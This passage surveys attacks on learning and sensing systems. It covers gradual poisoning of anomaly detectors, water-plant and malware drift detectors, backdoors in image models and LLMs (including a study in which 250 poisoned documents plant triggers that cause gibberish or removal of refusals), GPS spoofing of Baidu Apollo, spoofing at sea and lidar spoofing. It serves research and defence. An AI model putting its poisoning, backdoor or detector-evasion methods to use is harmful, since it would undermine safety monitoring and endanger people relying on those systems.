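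Accumulative poisoning is a two-stage attack on systems that learn from data in real time. First, the attacker sends inputs that barely change how the system treats ordinary data but make it much more sensitive to later updates. A small final batch then causes most of the damage. With a live feed, an attacker who can observe the model can choose each input based on how the model responded to the last one. Someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to prepare everything before training starts and usually can't choose the order in which the model sees it.

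A chart of the readings would expose the first stage of the attack, because the false readings swing by up to 40 units above or below the mean. A test on ordinary readings would miss it, because the tank alarm still accepts all of them.

### Boiling frogs on a network

Researchers had tested gradual poisoning on real types of detector by 2009. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, published that year, concerns detectors that monitor traffic on all the links of a large backbone network. These detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. They treat traffic that fits those patterns as normal and raise an alarm when too much traffic does not fit.

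The attacker wants to flood a route through the network later without setting off the alarm. To prepare, they add junk traffic, called chaff, to that route while the detector is collecting training data. The extra variation makes PCA treat changes on the route as one of the network's normal patterns. This widens the range of traffic the system accepts, much like widening the tank alarm's tolerance.

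Adding a large amount of chaff in one training period works quickly but is easy to notice. In a "boiling frog" attack, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more in each training period. Each retraining uses data that are already slightly poisoned, so the detector accepts a little more chaff in the next period. In the experiments, this method needed far less chaff and took only moderately longer. Even small attacks could undermine a detector that otherwise worked well.

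In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also tested poisoning against this kind of detector and developed a defence. The detectors in both studies are much simpler than the neural networks that engineers have since proposed for industrial plants, and researchers disagree about whether those networks are equally easy to poison.

### Can an attacker poison an industrial detector?

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, concluded that such detectors resist poisoning, but the later paper by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai concluded that poisoning works. The two papers share a lead author, a type of detector, a dataset and both methods of generating poison. Yet Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai present their work as the first demonstration and do not discuss the earlier result.

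The dataset comes from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It contains 51 measurements per second from seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In one attack, the attacker falsely reports a low water level so that the plant keeps filling a tank until it overflows.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns only from normal data, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error is the residual. In both studies, the attacker knows everything about the detector and falsifies a sensor's readings, so the plant's controller and the detector receive the same false value. The detector in both studies learns only from data that did not set off the alarm.

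One method of generating poison moves the false readings from normal values towards the planned attack in the largest steps that don't cause an alarm. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poison would alter the trained model.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Ten, as recorded at the plant | Seven of the same ten, recreated in normal data |
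| Signals the detector monitors | Two, or four in some repeats | Three or four |
| Length of sequence it examines | 2 readings | 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings |
| Data used for training | Recent data ten times as long as the attack | All the normal data first, then recent data for each update |
| Result | No attack succeeded at full strength | All seven succeeded in at least one setting |

In the earlier study, most of the recorded attacks set a sensor far outside its normal range. Kravchik and Shabtai could not poison the detector into accepting any of the ten attacks at full strength, so they tried weaker versions. The detector accepted four of these, including one that needed no poison because its residual was already below the alarm threshold. Monitoring two more signals stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the other.

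In the later study, a detector that examined two readings at a time accepted all seven attacks after 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. Longer sequences made poisoning harder. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, the first method still succeeded for six attacks but needed 5 to 39 poisoned sequences.

The number of signals can't explain the disagreement, because both studies gave the detector the same four signals for two of the attacks. The earlier study found no poison that worked even for a much weaker attack, while the later one needed only one or two poisoned sequences in its easiest setting. The recreated attacks may explain the difference. Kravchik and colleagues did not know the true readings during the recorded attacks, so they applied the same changes to data from normal operation. The other signals in such data may not show how a real plant would have responded to the attack.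 The studies also trained their detectors and measured attack strength differently, so the cause remains uncertain.

The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On artificial signals, the later study found that an attacker with unlimited time could poison the detector into accepting almost anything its last layer could represent. But many of the attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data, which Kravchik and colleagues describe as a certain inherent robustness. Together, the studies suggest that attackers can poison these detectors but often need a large amount of poisoned data to do so.

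Simple changes to the detector make poisoning even harder. One is lowering the threshold, which in the water-plant tests could be as low as 0.05, a quarter of the usual setting, without causing false alarms. Another is examining more readings at a time, which reduced the detector's overall accuracy score by only 2 to 4%. Running two detectors side by side also helped. On an artificial signal, one attack went undetected after 8 poisoned sequences when the detector examined 2 readings at a time, and after 5 when it examined 22, but it took 62 to get past both detectors together.

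### Poisoning a plant that reacts

A working plant reacts to poisoned data, and tests on recorded data can't show that reaction. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the tests to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers often use to compare control methods.

In one attack, the attacker adds 7 units to the measured flow of liquid out of a vessel called the separator. The controller partly closes a valve to correct the apparent excess, and liquid builds up behind it. After 2.88 hours, the attacker restores the true reading. The controller reopens the valve, liquid surges into the next vessel, and the plant shuts down for safety. As in the earlier example of an overheating engine, the harm appears after the false readings have stopped.

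Without poisoning, the detector would notice such an attack. But poisoning it was difficult because each poisoned reading also made the controllers adjust other parts of the plant, which changed other signals and set off the alarm. Poisoned readings sent at the wrong moment could also shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the plant would react and another to predict shutdowns. With both, they poisoned the detector for all four attacks they had designed.

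This success again required detailed knowledge of the target. In a separate test on artificial signals, the researchers created poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different type of neural network. The poison failed in all 70 combinations of settings. It lowered the second network's residuals by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the type of detector would therefore be much less likely to succeed, at least with these methods.

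### Backdoors that make a system miss a hazard

Unlike these attacks, which change how a system treats a whole range of data, a backdoor changes its behaviour only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose an attacker tampers with the training data for a car's camera system by adding pictures of pedestrians beside an unusual blue pattern, labelled "empty road". The model learns to recognise pedestrians from the thousands of correctly labelled pictures, but it also learns that the blue pattern means an empty road. It passes every ordinary test because no test picture contains the pattern. If the attacker later puts the pattern beside a real crossing, the car does not recognise the people on it.

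With this kind of backdoor, an attacker can choose when and where the car's AI system misses a danger. The attack requires no slow drift, false sensor data or access to the car, and the camera works correctly.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. Large language models learn from so many web pages that even 0.1% of them would be impractical to control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

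Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

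The result was similar for other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German. Another, which the researchers added during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

In the tank alarm, by contrast, the attacker's share of the readings determines how far the mean moves, because every honest reading pulls it back. Part of the difference is probably that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them gives the model no examples of the right response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. If the pattern continues, larger training sets will make the attack easier, because they give an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

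The study does not show that 250 documents could make a deployed system overlook a hazard, because none of its backdoors did this. The closest one removed refusals, but it used poisoned fine-tuning examples, which are harder for an outsider to plant than web pages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in web text survive the safety training that developers apply before release. Nor did they test models with more than 13 billion parameters, or complex behaviour such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a successful backdoor may not last.

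### Poisoning the detector that watches for change

Some systems use a second detector, called a drift detector, to flag new data that differ too much from the old. A person checks the most unusual cases before the system learns from them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether an attacker can poison a drift detector together with the malware classifier it supports.

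In the experiments, analysts inspected the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual and blocked any malware among them. To get through, a malicious file had to look harmless to the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training files. They also could not give files false labels, so they added a trigger to genuinely harmless files and submitted those for training. They wanted the classifier to associate the trigger with harmless software and accept malware that contained it.

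Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder to compress each file's features into a few numbers and measures how far the result is from the centre of each class. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the original features from those numbers. It can't place many different poisoned files near the centre of the harmless class and still tell them apart, so it places files with the trigger further away. Malware with the same trigger then looks unusual too, and the analysts are more likely to inspect it.

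The attacker therefore has to choose the amount of poison carefully. Yang and colleagues tested this on Windows and Android software, with training updates that added only the attacker's files. Ordinary new files would also affect where the autoencoder places the trigger, so the best amount of poison could differ in practice. An attacker could try to find this amount using a copy of the system, but the copy would have to behave much like both the real classifier and the real drift detector.

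## False satellite positions

Poisoning a detector requires access to its training data. A satellite receiver is easier to attack because it calculates its position from radio signals that anyone with a suitable transmitter nearby can imitate. False satellite positions are well documented outside the laboratory, but mostly on ships with human crews. The evidence on self-driving cars comes from recorded drives, simulators and one slow test vehicle.

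### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which the signal leaves it. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. Its clock is much less accurate than the satellites' atomic clocks, so every distance it measures contains the same unknown error. For satellite *i*,

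measured distance = |*p* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*

where *p* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

A one-dimensional version has a transmitter at each end of a straight road 3,000 metres long. Light covers 300 metres per microsecond, so a receiver 1,200 metres from transmitter A gets A's signal after 4 microseconds and B's after 6. It computes

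distance from A = (3,000 + 300 × (4 − 6)) / 2 = 1,200 metres

A wrong clock changes both times equally, so the difference between them stays the same. An attacker can change that difference by replacing the signals. If A's signal arrives a microsecond late and B's a microsecond early, both times become 5 microseconds and the computed distance becomes 1,500 metres. Shifting the signals by only 3.3 nanoseconds each, again in opposite directions, moves the position by one metre.

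If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver's clock is wrong but the position it computes doesn't change. Counterfeit signals from a single antenna all travel the same path to a receiver, so the distance from the antenna delays them all equally. All receivers that lock on to those signals therefore compute the same false position, wherever they are.

### Jamming, jumps and gradual pull-away

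Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* explains that satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The effect depends on what the transmitter sends.

| Interference | What reaches the receiver | What the position looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise that drowns out the satellites | Missing, frozen or erratic |
| Abrupt false position | Strong counterfeit signals that do not match the receiver's true position | A sudden jump, often a physically impossible one |
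| Gradual pull-away | Counterfeit signals that match the genuine ones at first and then slowly diverge | A plausible track that slowly leaves the true one |

Jamming leaves the system without a reading, and a system that detects the gap can slow down or use other sensors. A jump supplies a false reading but produces a large residual. Like the slow drifts described earlier, a gradual pull-away produces neither a gap nor a large residual.

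A small position error is also much harder to produce than a large one. An attacker can make a ship appear to be at an airport by broadcasting the same signals to everyone in range, but to shift a car's position by half a metre, the attacker has to know where the car really is to within a few centimetres and keep adjusting the counterfeit signals as the car moves.

### Why engineers expected sensor fusion to stop spoofing

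A self-driving car must determine its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. Satellite receivers can do this with corrections from ground stations, but tall buildings and atmospheric effects often degrade their accuracy. Cars therefore combine satellite positions with data from motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and from a lidar locator, which matches laser scans of the surroundings to a detailed stored map.

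Many engineers believed that sensor fusion could defeat spoofing in practice, because the satellite position is only one of several inputs. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that already ran taxi services in China. The software uses a Kalman filter and rejects any reading that differs too much from the filter's prediction. It receives one satellite position and five lidar positions per second.

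Shen and colleagues first searched for the false satellite positions that would push the car's estimated position furthest sideways. They used a four-minute recording of a real drive, divided into overlapping windows of ten satellite readings each. On an ordinary road, an error of 0.895 metres is enough to take the car off the road, and 2.405 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. In 76% of the windows, the most damaging false positions they found produced an error of less than 0.895 metres.

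Fusion therefore made the attack harder. The first false position could move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and the lidar corrected most of that before the next false position arrived. The error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres in artificial data without sensor noise, but it passed 2 metres in 14% of the windows from the real drive.

### How the false signal takes over

In those 14% of windows, the error grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It depends on how much weight the filter gives each source. Suppose a false satellite position is always 1 metre to the right of the true one, and five correct lidar positions arrive between consecutive satellite readings. The weights in this table are invented for illustration.

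| | Filter and lidar confident | Filter and lidar uncertain | Lidar rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by each satellite reading | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the gap closed by each lidar reading | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Error left after five lidar readings | 17% | 77% | 100% |
| Eventual error in the estimate | 0.06 m | 0.65 m | 1 m |

In the first column, the lidar removes almost all of the error each second. In the second, the lidar locator flags its measurements as unreliable, perhaps because of rain or an outdated map, so the filter relies more on the satellite position. If the attacker then increases the offset, the estimate can move so far that the correct lidar positions look like outliers. The filter's outlier test, which is meant to exclude bad data, then rejects them and accepts the false satellite positions, so nothing corrects the estimate, as the third column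 shows.

Shen and colleagues compared the windows with and without this effect and found that it was most strongly linked to high uncertainty in the filter's estimate at the start and high uncertainty in the lidar position. The correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44), so these conditions make a take-over more likely but do not guarantee it. Both conditions result from ordinary sensor noise and inaccurate algorithms. A manufacturer who tested the software only with clean simulated data could therefore conclude that it was safe.

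As in the earlier lane example, the controller compensates for the false position estimate and steers the car out of its lane in the direction opposite to the false shift. Apollo used its perception module only to detect obstacles and relied on localisation to keep the car on the road. Even a working camera therefore did not reveal the problem, although checking the estimate against lane markings might have.

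### What FusionRipper achieved

An attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty from outside, so in FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker infers it from the car's movement. In the first stage, the attacker keeps the false position a small, constant distance from the true one. Apollo's localisation error is normally about 5 centimetres, so if the car drifts about 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period. The attacker then increases the offset exponentially.

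The researchers tested the attack on six recordings of real drives, one from the Apollo team in California and five from KAIST Complex Urban, a public dataset for testing self-driving systems. They allowed up to two minutes for each attack and tried 180 combinations of the initial offset and its growth rate.

| Test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
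| Settings found in advance on other recordings, average of five | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| First stage only, Apollo recording | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Second stage only, Apollo recording | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions, Apollo recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

With the best settings, successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. But the results in the first row are a best case, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing which ones worked on each recording, and the best combination was different for all six recordings. The second row is closer to what an attacker could expect, provided that they first practise on the same model of car, for example by booking rides in a self-driving taxi and stopping each trial before the car leaves the road. The researchers calculated that this practice would take an average of 42 trips of 90 seconds each.

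The percentages should also be read with care because the attacks were not independent. The researchers started one at every satellite reading, or once per second in the Apollo recording, so many attacks overlapped and would have met the same uncertain period. A 97% success rate therefore shows that such periods were frequent on these drives, but six recordings cannot show how common they are on other roads.

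In some respects, the researchers made the test harder for the attacker. They chose the three KAIST recordings of ordinary roads in which the filter's uncertainty was lowest, plus both suitable motorway recordings. The KAIST dataset had no map for the lidar locator, so they assumed the lidar always gave the correct position. But they also gave it a fixed level of uncertainty, which removed any moments when a real lidar's uncertainty would have been lower than usual.

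Shen and colleagues ran these tests by inserting false positions into recorded data, without transmitting a false signal or attacking a car. They assumed that the victim's receiver would accept the false positions with the same apparent accuracy as genuine ones, and that an attacker following in another car could track the victim to within about 6 centimetres. When they tripled the assumed errors, the attack's success rate on the Apollo recording fell from 98% to 84.3% for making the car leave the road and from 97% to 74.2% for making it enter the oncoming lane.

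To test the car's reaction, they calculated how Apollo's steering would change the recorded sensor data, and the attack succeeded in 97.0% and 93.9% of cases. They also ran the complete driving system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

It remains unclear whether cars from competitors such as Waymo have the same weakness, because Apollo's was the only production-quality fusion software available to the researchers. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other fusion programs, but random false positions also took those off the road in more than 95% of cases. Both programs had normal errors of 1 to 2 metres, far too large for a self-driving car.

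### Attacks timed to the car's movement

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the motion sensors' readings and the take-over effect. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security conference paper, argues that this finding understates the importance of motion. The filter uses acceleration and rotation to predict the car's next position, so changes in movement also affect how much it relies on the satellites.

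The researchers built their own fusion filter and gave it artificial, noise-free data for different kinds of movement. As acceleration increased, the filter gave more weight to satellite positions. The same false positions then pushed the estimate further sideways, up to 31% further than expected in the fastest and sharpest turns. At a steady 2 metres per second, the sharpness of a turn made almost no difference.

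Cars were most vulnerable while accelerating or cruising fast. An attacker can recognise both conditions from outside without waiting for the car to drift in its lane, and could even force it to stop and accelerate again by braking in front of it. The new attack starts during one of these phases and increases the offset exponentially from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues compared it with FusionRipper on one recorded Baidu dataset, adding large errors to the false positions to make the test more realistic.

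| | FusionRipper | Attack timed to movement |
|---|---|---|
| Success, off the road | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Success, into the oncoming lane | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean time, off the road | 20.2 s (standard deviation 12.3 s) | 16.6 s (3.6 s) |
| Mean time, into the oncoming lane | 24.5 s (13.2 s) | 21.8 s (2.9 s) |

The mean times differ by only about 3 seconds, but the new attack is much more predictable. It never took longer than 32 seconds, while FusionRipper sometimes took almost 80. That helps an attacker who wants the car to leave the road at a particular place, but it also gives a defender a fairly consistent deadline.

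The comparison favours the new attack in two ways. The new attack started only in phases of the drive that suited it, while FusionRipper started at random points. FusionRipper's times also include the search for an uncertain period, but the new attack's times leave out the wait for the car to accelerate or reach a steady speed. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence that timing matters than that one method is better.

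The two papers' findings on motion conflict less than they first appear to. Shen and colleagues looked for the cause of complete take-overs in one short drive with normal sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured how movement increases the effect of a given false position. Noise could create the opportunity for a take-over, which acceleration could then enlarge.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real vehicle running Apollo on a closed road. At speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second, it hit the kerb both on a straight road and in a turn. This shows that the error carries through from localisation to steering on real equipment. But the researchers inserted the false positions in software because they could not legally transmit counterfeit satellite signals. The vehicle's top speed was 4.5 metres per second, about 16 km/h, so the finding about high-speed cruising is based on simulations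 and recorded data.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

Ships' satellite receivers have accepted false signals many times. The best-known recent case is the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to Jeddah in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. According to Down To Earth, the ship appeared to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and start moving in a new direction. The crew became disoriented, and the salvage took more than five weeks.

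Large ships continuously broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which normally gets the position from the ship's satellite receiver. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the Antonia's AIS track, including one to a place about 80 kilometres inland. An industry analyst quoted in The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) called the track highly erratic and said that a British maritime security office had reported interference in the preceding days.

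Three days after the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, the maritime tracking company Windward said spoofing was the likely cause, according to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025). Two days later, an executive at another tracking company concluded that false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions, according to *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025). The second article calls this "jamming" but describes spoofing. Inside GNSS notes that the ship's operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed the cause, and no official investigator appears to have published a report.

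There is strong evidence that the ship broadcast false positions, but weaker evidence that those positions caused the grounding, because an AIS track does not show what the officers believed, whether they checked the radar, or how they steered. Investigators with access to the bridge recordings could answer those questions.

### Spoofing across the world's shipping

Spoofing at sea has been reported for years. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, says in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that in 2017 it publicised large-area spoofing in the Black Sea. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 incidents involving 1,311 civilian vessels from 2016 onwards, all linked to Russia.

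In a later, much larger study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position and flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports in a 30-minute period were flagged. They then looked for places where many ships had episodes at the same time, since a faulty transmitter affects only one ship.

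They found 31 such areas. Thirteen had both a distinctive pattern and outside evidence of spoofing, and another nine had only the pattern. The evidence for the remaining nine was less conclusive. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, but in a few areas the interference lasted for days.

The false tracks were mainly straight lines in 14 areas, mainly circles in 11 and irregular in five. In the last area, off Israel and Gaza, ships repeatedly appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that defences against drones or missiles caused this and that the ships were not the intended targets. A single transmitter would also make ships appear at the same false position, as explained earlier.

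On 21 January 2025, almost four months before the *Antonia* ran aground, the cargo ship *Charmous* and at least 11 other ships nearby in the Red Sea appeared to jump onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan. According to Raymaker and colleagues, these false tracks had the same latitude as the *Antonia*'s to five decimal places, or about one metre. This suggests that one source was sending the same false track to every ship in range, and makes it unlikely that someone was steering the *Antonia* in particular towards the shoals.

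The number of affected ships depends heavily on how "affected" is defined. In the Gulf of Mexico, Raymaker and colleagues counted 13 vessels when they required a sustained episode and 1,196 when a single abnormal report was enough. They also found the event, which occurred on 31 December 2024, in public US government data. They suggest that military testing or operations might explain it, but AIS data cannot show who transmitted a signal.

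Reports of Windward's figures also conflict. Schuler reports that false jumps in early 2025 averaged 6,300 kilometres, while Inside GNSS gives 6,300 kilometres as the size of some of the largest. Either way, even a basic plausibility check would catch jumps this large.

The Strait of Hormuz was already one of the 13 areas with the strongest evidence of spoofing more than a year before the Iran war of 2026 led to widespread interference in the Persian Gulf. Spoofing can therefore continue or return in one place for long enough that ships could be warned before they enter the area.

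### False terrain warnings in aircraft

Interference meant for other targets can also affect aircraft. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If an aircraft is flying at 3,000 metres over a plain and a false signal places it among mountains 3,500 metres high, the system tells the pilots to climb immediately, although there is nothing in front of them. Airline crews have reported such false warnings after flying through areas with spoofing.

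A crew that has had several false warnings may hesitate at a real one or switch off the function, as drivers may after phantom braking. A false position can also directly cause the system to miss a danger. If it places an aircraft over the sea when the aircraft is approaching high ground, the system finds no obstacle on its map and may give no map-based warning. Many aircraft also have a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground, but it points down and so detects a steep slope ahead much later than the system could with a correct position.

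### Gradual deception outside the laboratory

The ship cases show that attackers can make real receivers report false positions over large areas, often for long periods. The reported positions jumped suddenly, sometimes onto land, and human crews decided how to respond, so these cases are not evidence that anyone has gradually misled an AI system until it could no longer avoid an accident.

The Georgia Tech study could not have found most gradual attacks, because its method detects sudden changes that affect many ships. If an attacker shifts one ship's reported position sideways by 1 metre per second, which could pass for the effect of a current, the position is wrong by 10.8 kilometres after three hours, but each report is still close to the filter's prediction. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss attacks that stay within plausible limits, and they exclude anything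 that affects a single vessel. The lack of gradual cases in their results is therefore not evidence that none occurred.

In 2013, with the owner's permission, a team from the University of Texas demonstrated a gradual attack on a large yacht in the Mediterranean by slowly shifting its satellite position. The crew made small course corrections to bring the displayed track back to the planned route, and each correction took the yacht further off that route. The attacks on Apollo use the same mechanism, but on the yacht people made the corrections. Shen and colleagues also list spoofing demonstrations on drones and Tesla cars, though spoofing a receiver is only one part of the attack they propose. In a possible hostile case in 2011, Iran captured an American drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that false satellite positions had made it land. American officials disputed the claim.

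Some false positions at sea are meant to deceive distant observers, not the ship that reports them. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that had probably falsified their own AIS reports. The tanker *Hyperion*, for example, appeared to circle on land near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. A false track was less suspicious than switching AIS off, which would have alerted insurers and ports. Anyone near the harbour could see where the tanker was, but a regulator or trading firm relying on satellite tracking would have recorded the wrong movements.

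## Hidden and displaced objects

False satellite signals mislead a vehicle about its own position. Laser light aimed at its lidar can do the same. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used it to shift real ground vehicles' lidar-computed positions by more than 4.2 metres. The attacks below leave the vehicle's computed position correct, but use similar light, printed patterns or placed objects to make a car, a pedestrian or a road sign disappear or seem further away.

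### How an error passes from detection to planning

Detection finds the objects in a single frame, which is one camera image or lidar scan. If a camera takes 20 frames a second, a missed detection leaves the car without new information about that object for a twentieth of a second, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels one metre. The tracker normally fills this gap by keeping a record of each object, called a track, and assuming that an object missing from one frame has kept moving as before.

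Trackers start a track only after several consecutive detections and delete it only after several consecutive misses, as Wang, Luo and colleagues explain in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Baidu Apollo needs 4 detections and 6 misses, the open-source system Autoware needs 3 and 5, and one research design needs 4 and 40.

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance of hiding it in six given frames in a row, but only a 1.5% chance for 40 frames. Even an attack that works in 98% of frames has only a 45% chance of hiding it for 40 frames. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that attacks aimed only at detection needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which no existing attack achieved.

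If the tracker does delete the track, the car loses more time than the attack lasts. After the object reappears, Apollo requires four more detections before it starts a new track. At 20 frames a second, that takes 0.2 seconds, more than half of the decisive third of a second in the earlier braking example.

Small errors in a track grow when the tracker predicts an object's future position. Suppose false readings in five frames, spaced 0.2 seconds apart, each move the car ahead another 0.2 metres further away. If the tracker accepts them, the car's estimated position is wrong by 1 metre and its estimated speed by 1 metre per second, so the position predicted for three seconds later is wrong by 4 metres. The false speed also outlasts the false readings, because the tracker corrects it only gradually.

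An error in the plan is the first error to change how the car moves. A planner that brakes late uses up the available time. One that speeds up because the road seems to be clearing also leaves less time to brake safely, because a faster car needs more room to stop.

The smoothing that makes one missed frame harmless therefore also preserves a false track. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues give rules for following an error through a vehicle, one of which is that tracking can turn an error in only some frames into a continuous one.

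### False points inside the camera's view

A camera measures an object's direction but cannot directly measure its distance. In the Duke-led study *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues used this weakness to attack systems that combine a camera with lidar.

Straight lines from the camera past the edges of the car ahead and beyond enclose a region called a frustum. Anything inside it lines up with the car in the image. If an attacker places false lidar points there, a few metres behind the car, the camera's detection fits the false and genuine points equally well. The fusion software may then report the car at the false distance. In one example, 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind a car were enough, although the lidar also recorded 238 genuine points from the car. Hallyburton and colleagues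 leave open why points behind an object mislead neural networks so easily.

They tested seven algorithms on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. For every vehicle that an algorithm normally detected, they simulated attacks with 2 to 200 false points, placed from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it. This produced more than 75 million cases. The attacker knew roughly where the vehicle was but nothing about the algorithm, and could not interfere with the camera.

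Sensor fusion did stop cruder attacks. Attacks that placed points without regard to what the camera recorded generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms. The fourth, EPNet, was unreliable even without an attack, since nearly 40% of its detections were false.

Points inside the frustum were far more effective. For vehicles 15 to 40 metres away, the attacker could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases against any of the seven algorithms. At 35 metres, they could remove about half of the real vehicles from the output of every algorithm except EPNet.

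Those percentages count a vehicle as "attackable" if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. A successful combination usually existed, but a typical attempt would not necessarily succeed, and an attacker on the road could not try hundreds of combinations on the same frame. However, the attack did not require great precision. Randomly scattered points worked about as well as points copied from the outline of a real car, and for nearly all the algorithms the smallest number of points that worked averaged fewer than 20.

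The attack also got past defences designed for cruder spoofing. One of them, CARLO, rejects a detected object if too many lidar points appear to pass through it. Between 92% and 100% of the frustum attacks that worked without CARLO also worked with it. An attacker could also use CARLO to hide real vehicles. At 50 metres, false points placed behind a real car made CARLO discard the car in about 40% of cases.

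A false distance in one frame achieves little, so Hallyburton and colleagues also tested sequences. Their tracker received five positions a second and used a chi-squared test to reject implausible ones. In a motorway scene at 25 m/s, the attacker sent five false positions in one second, each further away than the last, so the car ahead appeared to accelerate away although it was travelling at the same speed as the victim. Adaptive cruise control would close the gap in response. In a scene at an intersection, the tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and predicted a collision just over a second later.

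The motorway scene is more worrying because it leads to a missed danger, but the experiment stopped at the false prediction and did not simulate a crash. The test of the complete Apollo software produced a false alarm instead. The researchers placed false points in front of the car ahead, and Apollo braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist. They had to alter recorded simulator data and replay Apollo's commands because they had no clear way to change the sensor data live. They also planned to test points behind the car, but found that Apollo could take almost no evasive action.

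On real equipment, Hallyburton and colleagues moved false points steadily towards and away from a car in front of a lidar, and repeated the experiment with the car moving. The lidar and the attacking laser stayed still throughout. A serious attack would have to target a lidar on a moving vehicle, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet fully demonstrated the necessary aiming and tracking.

### Removing objects, hijacking tracks and falsifying paths

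In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) made progress on that problem with an attack that deletes objects from lidar data. Many lidars keep only the strongest reflection from each direction, and the sensor or driving software then discards points that appear too close to the sensor. A strong false reflection at very short range therefore replaces the genuine one and is then discarded, leaving no points where, for example, a pedestrian is standing.

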